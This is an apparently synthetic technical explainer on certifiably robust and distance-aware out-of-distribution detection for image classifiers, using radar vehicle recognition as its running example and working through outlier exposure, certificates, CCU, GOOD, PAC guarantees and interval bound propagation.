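# Certifiably robust and distance-aware out-of-distribution detection

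## Unfamiliar inputs, confidence scores and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier has learned. The classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed set of classes, then assigns each new input to one of them. Inputs of the kinds it learned from are called in-distribution, and any others are called OOD inputs or outliers. An ordinary classifier has no label for outliers, so it gives them one of the existing labels. A detector gives each input a score and flags inputs that score below a set level.

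Many detectors do well on standard benchmarks but fail when someone deliberately alters the input. Certifiably robust detection provides a proof that an outlier's confidence score stays low under every small alteration of a specified kind. Distance-aware detection uses a network designed so that uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data.

In automatic target recognition, a wrong label can do harm and an opponent has a motive to cause one. Suppose a radar classifier has learned ten types of military vehicle and receives an image of an eleventh. It should flag the image for a human analyst. MSTAR, a public collection of radar images from the late 1990s, has ten such types, including the T-72 and T-62 tanks, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Shaya (2026) reports in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that deep networks now label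 about 99% of its test images correctly, but that figure covers only the ten types. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) observed in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing recognition algorithms assume the same classes in training and in use, and handle unknown classes poorly.

An experiment by Shaya on a newer radar set of 40 civilian vehicles comes close to the eleventh-vehicle problem. For ten of the 40 types, the nearest training images were taken 45 degrees away from the radar's viewing angle in the test. The network assigned 89.5% of the test images of those ten types to one of the other thirty, compared with the 75% expected from uniform guessing. It was right 69% of the time on the types it had seen at the test angle, so an operator would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence. The network had also seen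 the ten types from other angles, so a truly new vehicle, for which no label is correct, is a harder case.

### Confidence and the threshold

For an input x, the last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K numbers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), called logits. A larger logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp f_k(x)}{\exp f_1(x) + \exp f_2(x) + \dots + \exp f_K(x)}$$

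The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. They sum to one, so with ten classes the confidence is at least 10%, and it equals 10% only when all ten logits are equal. The classifier has no "none of these" option, and the closest output to one is a flat distribution.

A clear image of a T-72 might yield a logit of 6 for T-72, 3 for T-62 and 0 for each of the other eight types. The exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and eight times 1, which add up to 431.5, so the confidence is 403.4/431.5, or 93.5%. If the operator accepts everything at or above 80%, the system reports a T-72. An image of an eleventh type of vehicle might yield logits of 2, 1 and eight zeros. The confidence is then 40.8%, and the image goes to the analyst. But another unfamiliar vehicle, a tank with much the same hull and turret as a T-72, might yield 5, 2 and eight zeros. Its confidence is 90.6%, so the system wrongly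 reports a T-72.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent that last case, because the training loss covers only images of the ten types. The evidence for a high logit can also come from the ground around the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on those frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The same ground would probably give a network some unwarranted confidence about a new vehicle, though the study did not test new vehicles.

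### Outlier exposure

The obvious remedy is to show the network some outliers during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is small when the network gives high probability to the correct class y of a familiar image x. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier x′, and it is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. With ten classes, that minimum is log 10, about 2.30. For the deceptive tank above, at 90.6% confidence, the second term would be 4.40, so training on such an image pushes its logits together. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

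The method is practical because the outliers used in training need not resemble the ones that turn up later. Hendrycks and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and trained it for ten more passes with a large collection of web images as outliers. On outliers from other datasets, the AUC (the chance that a random familiar image scores above a random outlier) rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Variety in the training outliers mattered, since a network trained with noise-distorted images instead memorised the look of the noise and detected new outliers no better than before.

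Outlier exposure also works on radar images. In an experiment from *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), a classifier was trained on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles and then tested with the other three. Outlier exposure outperformed the basic classifier by a large margin at every training-set size, from one to 25 images per class.

Outlier exposure can lower accuracy in ways that the usual accuracy figure may not show. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure lost over 10% in accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions. For a vehicle classifier, the analogous case would be a known truck in new terrain. In the same experiments, outlier exposure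 improved detection on most sets of outliers but not on handwritten digits, probably because the digits look so unlike natural photographs. It is therefore worth asking a supplier which outliers it used in training.

### A small change restores the confidence

Outlier exposure lowers a network's confidence at the outliers but does not control its confidence on inputs near them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a chimpanzee, which fits none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier classified it as a dog with 100% confidence, while a network trained with outlier exposure gave its top class only 15%, close to the 10% that is the minimum possible with ten classes. The team then searched for small changes to the photograph that would raise the second network's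 confidence, moving no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered photograph still looks like the same chimpanzee, but the network with outlier exposure classified it as a dog with 100% confidence.

Other images can fool the detector as the chimpanzee did. When Bitterwolf and colleagues altered 1,000 outliers from CIFAR-100, a companion set with different classes, the AUC of the network with outlier exposure fell from 92.4% to 11.0%. In 89 of 100 pairs, the altered outlier scored at least as high as a real image from the ten classes. An attacker able to make such changes would therefore do better against this detector than against one that guesses at random, which would have an AUC of 50%. The normally trained network ended at 13.0%, so outlier exposure gave no benefit under attack.

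More recently, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) found similar results for plain softmax confidence in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. They attacked outliers shown to normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and the AUC was 57.8% when each pixel could change by up to 2/255, 25.1% at 4/255 and 3.8% at 8/255.

### Balls, threat models and certificates

A defence against small changes to an image needs a definition of "small". The L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. The L2 ball of radius r contains every image within Euclidean distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. The L-infinity ball allows a faint change to every pixel, while the L2 ball allows either a faint change to every pixel or a strong change to a few.

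The same radius allows very different changes under the L2 and L-infinity norms. A radar image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 values. Moving each of them by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.01 × √16,384 = 1.28. An L2 ball of radius 1.28 therefore contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 0.01, but it also contains the image in which one pixel goes from black to white. A buyer needs to know both the norm and the radius to interpret a guarantee.

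The threat model is the set of changes that an attack may use or that a guarantee covers. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the L-infinity ball and kept only valid images, with all values between 0 and 1. Repainting a vehicle, turning it or putting a net over it would normally change many pixels by far more than 0.01, so a ball of radius 0.01 would not include such changes.

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the detection score over the whole ball around one input. For a network trained with GOOD, the team's own method, the proof showed that no image within 0.01 of the chimpanzee photograph would receive a confidence above 22.7%. With a threshold of 80%, every version of the photograph inside that ball would go to the analyst, however it was produced. Because each certificate covers only the ball around one image, describing a detector as a whole requires computing certificates for many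 test outliers and summarising them.

### AUC and FPR95

The usual measure of detection performance is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the percentage of pairs of one in-distribution test input and one test outlier in which the in-distribution input has the higher score. A perfect detector gets 100%. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it also doesn't show which threshold to use for flagging outliers.

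The standard formula counts a tie as half a success, so a useless classifier that gives every class 10% on every input gets 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a conservative version that counts ties as zero, so the same classifier gets 0%. The difference matters when a network is so confident that the computer rounds many scores to exactly 100%, which creates ties.

FPR95 is the share of outliers that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. Some papers use the name for a different quantity. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, set the threshold to catch 95% of outliers and report the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. Their 9.5% for CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure is computed this second way, so it is not directly comparable with figures computed the first way.

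### The worst case, bounded from both sides

Under attack, the quantity of interest is the worst-case AUC. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, define it as the AUC that remains when every outlier moves to the highest-scoring point in its own ball. With s for the score, x for a random familiar input, z for a random outlier and B(z) for the ball around it, this is

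$$\Pr\Big[\, s(x) > \max_{z' \in B(z)} s(z') \,\Big]$$

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, but it can be bounded. An attack searches the ball and returns the highest-scoring point it finds, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate gives an upper bound. Higher outlier scores can only lower the AUC, so the adversarial AUC, computed from attacks, is an upper bound on the true worst-case AUC, and the guaranteed AUC, computed from certificates, is a lower bound.

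In a toy example, three in-distribution inputs have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and three outliers, A, B and C, have the scores in the table. A tester would never see the third row.

| Score used for the outliers | A | B | C | Pairs won | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 8 of 9 | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Best attack found | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 6 of 9 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
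| True maximum in the ball | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 5 of 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Certificate | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 3 of 9 | 33.3% | 100% |

The worst-case AUC is somewhere between 33.3% and 66.7%. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof would raise the lower bound.

A high FPR95 is bad, so the attack gives the lower limit and the certificates give the upper limit, the reverse of AUC. With only three familiar inputs, accepting 95% of them means accepting all three, which sets the threshold at 0.55. Every certificate lies above that threshold, so the guaranteed FPR95 is 100%, the worst possible value, even though the guaranteed AUC is still well above zero. The same happens with real detectors. Meinke and colleagues found that their own detector had useful guaranteed AUCs but a guaranteed FPR95 at or near 100% on the outlier sets they tried.

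The interval between guaranteed and adversarial AUC can be narrow, as it is for the GOOD network. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Bitterwolf and colleagues report a guaranteed AUC of 42.3% and an adversarial AUC of 48.2% for the version they judged the best compromise. The attacks used 1,000 of the outliers and the certificates used all 10,000, so sampling error could put the true value outside this interval. Another network they compared, trained against attacks but without certificates, had an adversarial AUC of 74.5% and a guaranteed AUC of zero. The zero means only that nobody has proved a useful bound. This network may be more robust than GOOD, or a better attack may lower its adversarial AUC.

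### What the guarantee leaves out

In the formula for the worst-case AUC, the outlier z varies within its ball while the familiar input x stays fixed. Most work on certified detection likewise aims to stop altered outliers from passing as familiar, and usually provides no guarantee for altered inputs from the trained classes.

In the vehicle example, a certificate can guarantee that small changes to an image of the eleventh vehicle won't make the system report a T-72. But an opponent may instead alter the image of a real T-72 so that the system reports a truck, or lower the system's confidence on ordinary vehicles so that it raises too many flags and analysts begin to ignore them. Stoica and colleagues showed that attacks on familiar inputs work. When they pushed scores down instead of up, with changes of up to 8/255, the AUC of plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.9%.

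Meinke and colleagues deliberately leave familiar inputs out of their guarantee. Training a classifier to withstand altered members of its own classes is known to lower its accuracy on unaltered ones, and they wanted a detector that avoids this loss. They also argue that an imperceptible change should never turn an outlier into a member of a class, whereas a familiar image with a highly atypical perturbation might reasonably count as an outlier. This second argument is weaker for a buyer whose opponent chooses the perturbation, since a T-72 under an odd pattern of noise is still a T-72. Anyone who needs protection for both familiar inputs and outliers can combine a certified detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks, as the same team did in a further experiment, and accept lower accuracy.

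## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

A supplier who calls a detector "provable" may mean one of several guarantees. The proof may show that the classifier's confidence stays close to its minimum on inputs far from all the training data. It may limit the confidence everywhere inside a ball around one outlier. Or it may limit the share of outliers that go undetected across a whole stream of inputs. A buyer should find out which guarantee is on offer before looking at percentages, because a detector can have one and lack the others.

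| Guarantee | What it promises | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the data | Nearly equal class probabilities beyond a computable distance from every training image | Outliers that resemble the training images, such as another tank |
| Ball around an outlier | Confidence below a computed limit for every small alteration of that one image | Larger alterations, and outliers with no certificate or a weak one |
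| Detection rate | With high probability, at least a chosen share of outliers flagged | Which outliers make up the missed share, and any new kind of outlier |

### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common kind of classifier becomes more confident as its inputs become stranger. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region no unit switches between zero and a positive value. The logits in a region therefore have the form f(x) = Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed.

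Now take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number t. The scaled images lie on a straight ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can never come back to it. As there are only finitely many, the ray must eventually enter a region and stay there for good. From that point on, each logit is a straight line in t:

$$f_k(tx) = t\,(Vx)_k + a_k$$

The logit with the steepest slope grows faster than the others, and softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. Suppose the T-72 logit rises by 1 for each unit of t, the T-62 logit rises by 0.5, and the other eight stay at zero. The confidence in T-72 is 22.0% at t = 1, 88.0% at t = 5 and 99.3% at t = 10.

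The proof covers almost every ray, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues thought it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition unless its output were constant. They also ruled out some easy repairs, such as dividing all the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce confidence. Division only delays the rise in confidence, because the gap between logits still grows without limit. They concluded that preventing the problem seems to require changing the network's architecture.

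An older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, behaves as one would hope. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of bumps of the form exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), with one bump at every training point xₗ. Far from all the training points the bumps vanish, the logits approach zero and the probabilities even out. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

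$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.16 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%.

The result for ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without bound, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Two radar images of 128 by 128 pixels can be at most 128 apart in Euclidean distance, so a ray may leave the set of valid images before confidence has risen very far. Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall with distance, so a buyer who wants that behaviour has to ask for it.

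### Certified Certain Uncertainty

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, made such a change to the architecture. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), keeps an ordinary network and adds two estimates of density: how common images like x are among familiar inputs, and how common they are among outliers. The final probability of class y is a weighted average of the network's own answer and a flat 1/K:

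$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q_y(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\frac{1}{K}}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

Here q is the network's softmax output, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The result is close to q where the familiar density is much larger than the outlier density, and close to 1/K for every class where it is much smaller. The averaging moves all the class probabilities towards 1/K by the same factor, so it never changes which class is most probable.

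Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, sums of bell-shaped bumps around a set of centres. Each has 100 centres, and training adjusts the centres and widths together with the network. Meinke and Hein used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web images, for the outliers. They had considered more powerful density models, but these can assign high density to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and nobody knew how to control the density on such inputs. A Gaussian mixture is cruder, but a formula describes how it behaves far from the training data.

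The guarantee depends on keeping every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one during training. A wide Gaussian falls off more slowly than a narrow one, so at a large enough distance the outlier density is higher, whatever the heights of the Gaussians. For example, if a single familiar Gaussian of width 1 and a single outlier Gaussian of width 2 have the same centre and height, the ratio of familiar to outlier density at distance d is exp(−3d²/8). With ten classes and λ = 1, that limits the confidence to 26.4% at distance 2 and to 10.2% at distance 4, even if the network inside assigns 100% probability to one class.

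Theorem 3.1 of the paper extends this to full mixtures. For any tolerance ε, there is a computable distance beyond which no class gets a probability above (1 + ε)/K. This distance must cover the gap between the nearest training image and the relevant familiar centre, plus up to about 1.24 times the distance from that centre to the relevant outlier centre, plus a term that grows only slowly as ε shrinks. The theorem holds for any network inside the formula, including a ReLU network.

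CCU also comes with a bound for balls, in Corollary 3.1. Moving an image by at most R can bring it at most R closer to each familiar centre and at most R further from each outlier centre. Putting those extreme distances into the two mixtures gives the highest conceivable familiar density and the lowest conceivable outlier density. If b is the ratio of the first to the second, then everywhere in the ball

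$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,b/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}$$

With ten classes and b/λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 × 1.10/1.01, or about 10.9%, which is close to the minimum of 10%. With b/λ = 1 it is 55%, and with b/λ = 100 it is 99.1%, which is useless. The bound is also conservative, because an image can rarely be as close as possible to every familiar centre and as far as possible from every outlier centre at once.

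To test the bound, Meinke and Hein generated 200 images of uniform noise for each of five image datasets. Around each noise image they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the minimum, a limit of 11% with ten classes. They then attacked CCU and nine other methods inside those balls, with 500 steps of gradient search and 50 random restarts per image. An attack succeeded if it found an image that scored above the median familiar image.

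No attack on CCU succeeded, as its proof guarantees. Six of the other nine methods, including outlier exposure, failed on every noise image for all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure's AUC fell from 98.8% on unaltered noise to 0.0% after the attack. Averaging predictions over random deletions of the network's units did little better, with attack success rates from 72.5% to 100%. Only adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which trains the network on attacked outliers, came close to CCU. Attacks on it succeeded at most 3.5% of the time, but it has no such proof.

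The comparison favoured CCU because the balls were ones that CCU could certify, defined by its own measure of distance. This measure rescales the pixel space so that a change counts as larger in directions where the training images vary little. A version of ACET trained on noise within L-infinity balls failed against 95.5% of the attacks on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, because those balls overlapped little with CCU's. CCU had drawbacks on familiar inputs. Its error rate on CIFAR-100 was 25.9%, against 23.3% for the plain network, and on CIFAR-10 it gave 5.3% of ordinary test images a confidence below 11%. The vehicle system would send such images to the analyst along with the outliers.

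### Why the guarantee fails for nearby outliers

An image of an eleventh vehicle is harder to detect as an outlier than noise is, because it comes from the same sensor as the training images, at a similar scale and against similar ground. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested CCU on natural images, using L-infinity balls, and its guaranteed AUC was 0 on every set of outliers, including uniform noise.

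CCU's guaranteed AUC of zero on noise comes largely from the mismatch between the two kinds of ball. CCU's balls are ellipsoids in pixel space, so certifying an L-infinity ball, which is a cube, requires an ellipsoid large enough to contain it. For 32 by 32 colour images, the cube's corners are about 55 times as far from its centre as its faces are. CCU's distance can also stretch some directions up to 1,000 times as much as others. The ellipsoid is therefore so large that the confidence bound on noise exceeded the highest confidence on any familiar test image. Bitterwolf and colleagues stressed that, for noise at least, this result was due to incompatible threat models, and their attacks on noise left CCU's AUC at 100%.

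CCU is vulnerable to small changes in natural images. In attacks on CCU on CIFAR-10 that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, the AUC fell from 93.0% to 23.3% with outliers from CIFAR-100, and to 14.8% with outliers from SVHN. Both figures are far below the 50% of random guessing, so even a tighter proof could not have given a useful guarantee against these attacks. A buyer can reasonably expect CCU to flag the output of a broken sensor or a corrupted file if it is far enough from the training images, but the evidence gives no reason to expect CCU to flag a slightly altered image of an unfamiliar tank.

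### A ball around a chosen outlier

A guarantee for a ball does not have to depend on distance from the training data. The limit of 22.7% for the chimpanzee photograph came from GOOD, which trains the network itself to have low provable limits around outliers, including natural images that resemble the trained classes. This kind of guarantee is therefore more relevant to the eleventh vehicle, but it is easy to misread.

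A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Bitterwolf and colleagues called its phrase "worst case OOD detection" misleading. The phrase refers only to small balls around outliers that the tester has picked, though it sounds as if it covers arbitrary outliers. The reviewer pointed out that the method could, in principle, give no extra robustness on outliers from a new source.

A tester computes a certificate for an image already known to be an outlier. In use, the system receives an image of unknown origin that someone may already have altered, and the operator can't tell what the original was. Every new outlier has its own provable limit, but that limit may be 15% or 99%. Trust in the deployed detector therefore depends on the proofs for the test outliers and on an ordinary statistical assumption, which is unproven, that new outliers will resemble them.

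The objection has an empirical answer. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed their certificates on sets of outliers that the networks had never seen in training, and the guaranteed AUC was well above zero on almost all of them. The reviewer, who had doubted that this would happen, found the results very impressive and raised the paper's score from 5 to 8 after the rebuttal. But the results did not remove the reviewer's underlying concern that the outliers used in training may not represent those that turn up later.

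The bounds carried over worst to handwritten letters shown to a classifier of digits. The best guaranteed AUC there was 5.6%, although the same network separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUC of 98.7%. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the team also explained that provable detection is significantly harder on CIFAR-10 because the outliers used in training are more similar to its classes. Both cases suggest that the guarantee is weakest for outliers that look like the trained classes, as an eleventh tank would. Good certificates on noise or on images of empty fields are therefore poor evidence of how strong the guarantee will be for new vehicles.

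Another reviewer questioned the size of the balls. Research on altered images usually allows only changes too faint to notice, so that the true label stays the same. Changes to an outlier can be larger, because an unfamiliar truck remains unfamiliar under almost any change that does not turn it into one of the ten types. An ideal detector would flag it throughout a much larger region than the balls in these experiments.

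### A guaranteed detection rate

If new outliers are expected to resemble earlier ones, the guarantee can assume this. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) does so for "aliens", which are inputs from categories absent from the training data. Its PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is that, with high probability over the data collected, the detector catches at least a chosen share of the aliens. In the paper's example, a survey of freshwater insects, biologists want an alarm for 95% of the specimens from unknown species, and they know from experience roughly how common such specimens are.

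The method needs two samples. One is clean and contains only known categories. The other is an unlabelled sample from the field, in which a share α of the inputs are aliens, though nobody knows which ones. Any anomaly detector can then score both samples, with higher scores for stranger inputs. Let F₀, Fₘ and Fₐ be the shares of clean inputs, field inputs and aliens that score at or below a given value. The field sample is a mixture, so

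$$F_m = (1-\alpha)F_0 + \alpha F_a \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad F_a = \frac{F_m - (1-\alpha)F_0}{\alpha}$$

The right-hand equation gives the share of aliens that a threshold would miss, without requiring anyone to identify the aliens. Suppose that 10% of the vehicles in a batch of field images are of unknown types, and that 90% of the clean images and 81.5% of the field images score below the threshold. The threshold then misses (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1, or 5%, of the unknown vehicles. It catches the other 95% and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones.

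The division by α makes the estimate fragile. If the true figure for the field images were 82.0% instead of 81.5%, the missed share would be 10%, twice as high. The number of images needed reflects this. To have a probability of at least 1 − δ that the threshold misses no more than a share q + ε of the aliens, where q is the target and ε a margin for sampling error, each sample must contain more than

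$$n > \frac{1}{2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\;\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\Big(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2$$

inputs. For 95% certainty of catching at least 90% of the aliens, with q and ε both at 5%, each sample needs about 7,900 images if half the field images show aliens. It needs about 315,000 if a tenth do, and about 35 million if one in a hundred does.

Liu and colleagues found the formula pessimistic in experiments with artificial data. They aimed to catch 98% of aliens. When aliens made up a tenth of the field sample and each sample had 10,000 inputs, they caught 97.5% on average. The average fell to 71.0% when aliens made up a hundredth and each sample had only 100 inputs. On six standard datasets, where the target was 95%, they wrongly flagged from 3.6% to 26.9% of familiar inputs.

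Someone who does not know α can use an upper limit for it, and the guarantee still holds as long as aliens tend to get higher anomaly scores than familiar inputs. But when Liu and colleagues overestimated α by at most one percentage point, the detection rate rose by one to five points, while the false alarm rate rose by one to nearly 34 points.

The detection rate holds whether the anomaly detector is good or bad, though a bad one causes more false alarms. The assumption about the aliens is harder to satisfy. They may become more or less common after the threshold is set, but they must keep coming from the same distribution as those in the field sample. Liu and colleagues state that this makes their guarantee "not appropriate for adversarial settings". An opponent who fields a new vehicle, or alters the images of an old one, changes the distribution, and the guarantee stops holding without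 warning. Even with no opponent, a detector could catch 95% of unknown vehicles overall while missing every image of a type that accounts for 4% of them.

This guarantee is useful in routine work because it covers the number an operator most wants to know. It would suit a peacetime survey of vehicles on a road, with fresh samples collected regularly, better than recognizing targets that someone wants to hide.

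### Whether confidence is the right quantity to bound

Most certificates limit a classifier's confidence, so they are only as useful as confidence is for finding outliers. The 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that confidence is the wrong measure because it reflects which of the trained labels fits best, not whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

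Better training would not remove the difficulty, as a small example shows. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) consider two classes of numbers, centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier has a confidence of 50% at 0, where data are about 27% as dense as at the peaks. At 6, where the density is about 0.03% of its peak, the confidence is almost 100%. Thresholding the confidence would therefore flag the fairly common inputs near 0 and accept the very rare ones near 6.

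Both errors occur in real networks. In the 2025 experiments, networks gave low confidence to photographs from the familiar data that showed several objects, and the AUC between these photographs and true outliers was only about 60%. Confidence and similar scores had an average FPR95 of more than 60% across 14 models. Switching to a network's internal features does not necessarily help. A network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, and a detector that used distances between features had an AUC of 53.7%.

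Adding an explicit "none of these" class helps only when the training outliers resemble those the network is later given. One of the study's networks learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It then handled bottles and cans correctly, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

The argument is persuasive for networks trained only on their own classes. It is weaker against methods that train on outliers, which often detect new ones, although the hamsters show that such training can fall short. It also affects the guarantees differently. A certificate bounds the confidence over a ball that includes the unaltered image, so it cannot be lower than the confidence in that image. If a detector gives an unaltered image of an unfamiliar tank 90.6% confidence, the best possible certificate for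 it is 90.6%. A buyer should therefore check the ordinary AUC on similar vehicles first, and consider the guaranteed figure only if that AUC is good.

CCU comes closer to measuring whether an input is an outlier, because its formula weights the uniform confidence 1/K by an estimate of the probability that the input is one. But that estimate depends on a rough model of outliers fitted to web images. Liu and colleagues' detection rate does not depend on confidence, but a score that measures something other than whether an input is an outlier will cause more false alarms.

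Some proofs assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Morteza and Li proved that their score matches an ideal detector if the network's features form a Gaussian cluster for each class. On CIFAR-10, their score had an FPR95 of 37.2%, better than the 51.0% of plain confidence. But a rival score that is suboptimal according to their analysis did better still, at 33.0%. A supplier who offers such a theorem should also show that the features of the actual vehicle images follow the assumed distribution.

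For target recognition, the ball guarantee should take priority because only it covers deliberate changes to an image of a vehicle much like the ten. The buyer should choose the outliers for the certificates from real vehicles that the supplier has not used in training. A far-from-data guarantee is a useful addition. Meinke and colleagues later built both guarantees into a single detector, which an early version of their paper, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), describes as combining the advantages of CCU and GOOD.

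## Training a network whose confidence is bounded around outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues computed their certificates with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates lower and upper limits on every activation in the network, layer by layer. Their training method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), adjusts the network to lower the resulting upper limits on its confidence around outliers.

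### Interval bound propagation

The calculation starts with the pixels. If a pixel has the value 0.5 and the radius is 0.1, its limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, max(0, z). The highest possible weighted sum takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The lowest possible sum does the reverse. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it can be applied to the two limits directly. Meinke and colleagues write the step for layer l as

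$$\overline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big), \qquad \underline{x}^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\underline{x}^{(l-1)} + W_-\,\overline{x}^{(l-1)} + b\big)$$

Bars above and below a symbol mark its upper and lower bounds, W₊ and W₋ contain the positive and negative weights, b contains the biases, and σ is ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU.

A network with two inputs and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Both inputs, x₁ and x₂, equal 0.5, and each may change by up to 0.1. The hidden units are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The logit of class A exceeds that of class B by twice the sum of the two units.

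| Quantity | Value at the original input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Each hidden unit, after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Logit difference, A minus B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

With two classes, a logit difference of d gives class A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The original input therefore has a confidence of 50%, the minimum for two classes, and IBP certifies that no input in the ball has a confidence above 69.0%.

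The true maximum is lower because the two units cannot both reach 0.2 at the same input. The first reaches it only at (0.6, 0.4), and the second only at (0.6, 0.6). When both units are active, x₂ cancels out of their sum, leaving 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. When only one is active, the sum is also at most 0.2. The logit difference is therefore at most 0.4, and the confidence at most 59.9%. With an alarm threshold of 65%, this input would be safe from every attack in the ball, but IBP could not prove it.

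### Why the limits are loose, and looser in deep networks

IBP bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the inputs that units share. This can loosen the bounds, which is easiest to see without the ReLUs. The logit difference then contains −2x₂ from the first unit and +2x₂ from the second, which cancel, leaving 4x₁ plus a constant. The difference can therefore move by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 either way. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an equivalent form of IBP in which each layer multiplies the radius by the absolute values of its weights. In that form, the absolute values of −2 and +2 add up to 4 instead of cancelling, and the result is (4 + 4) × 0.1 = 0.8.

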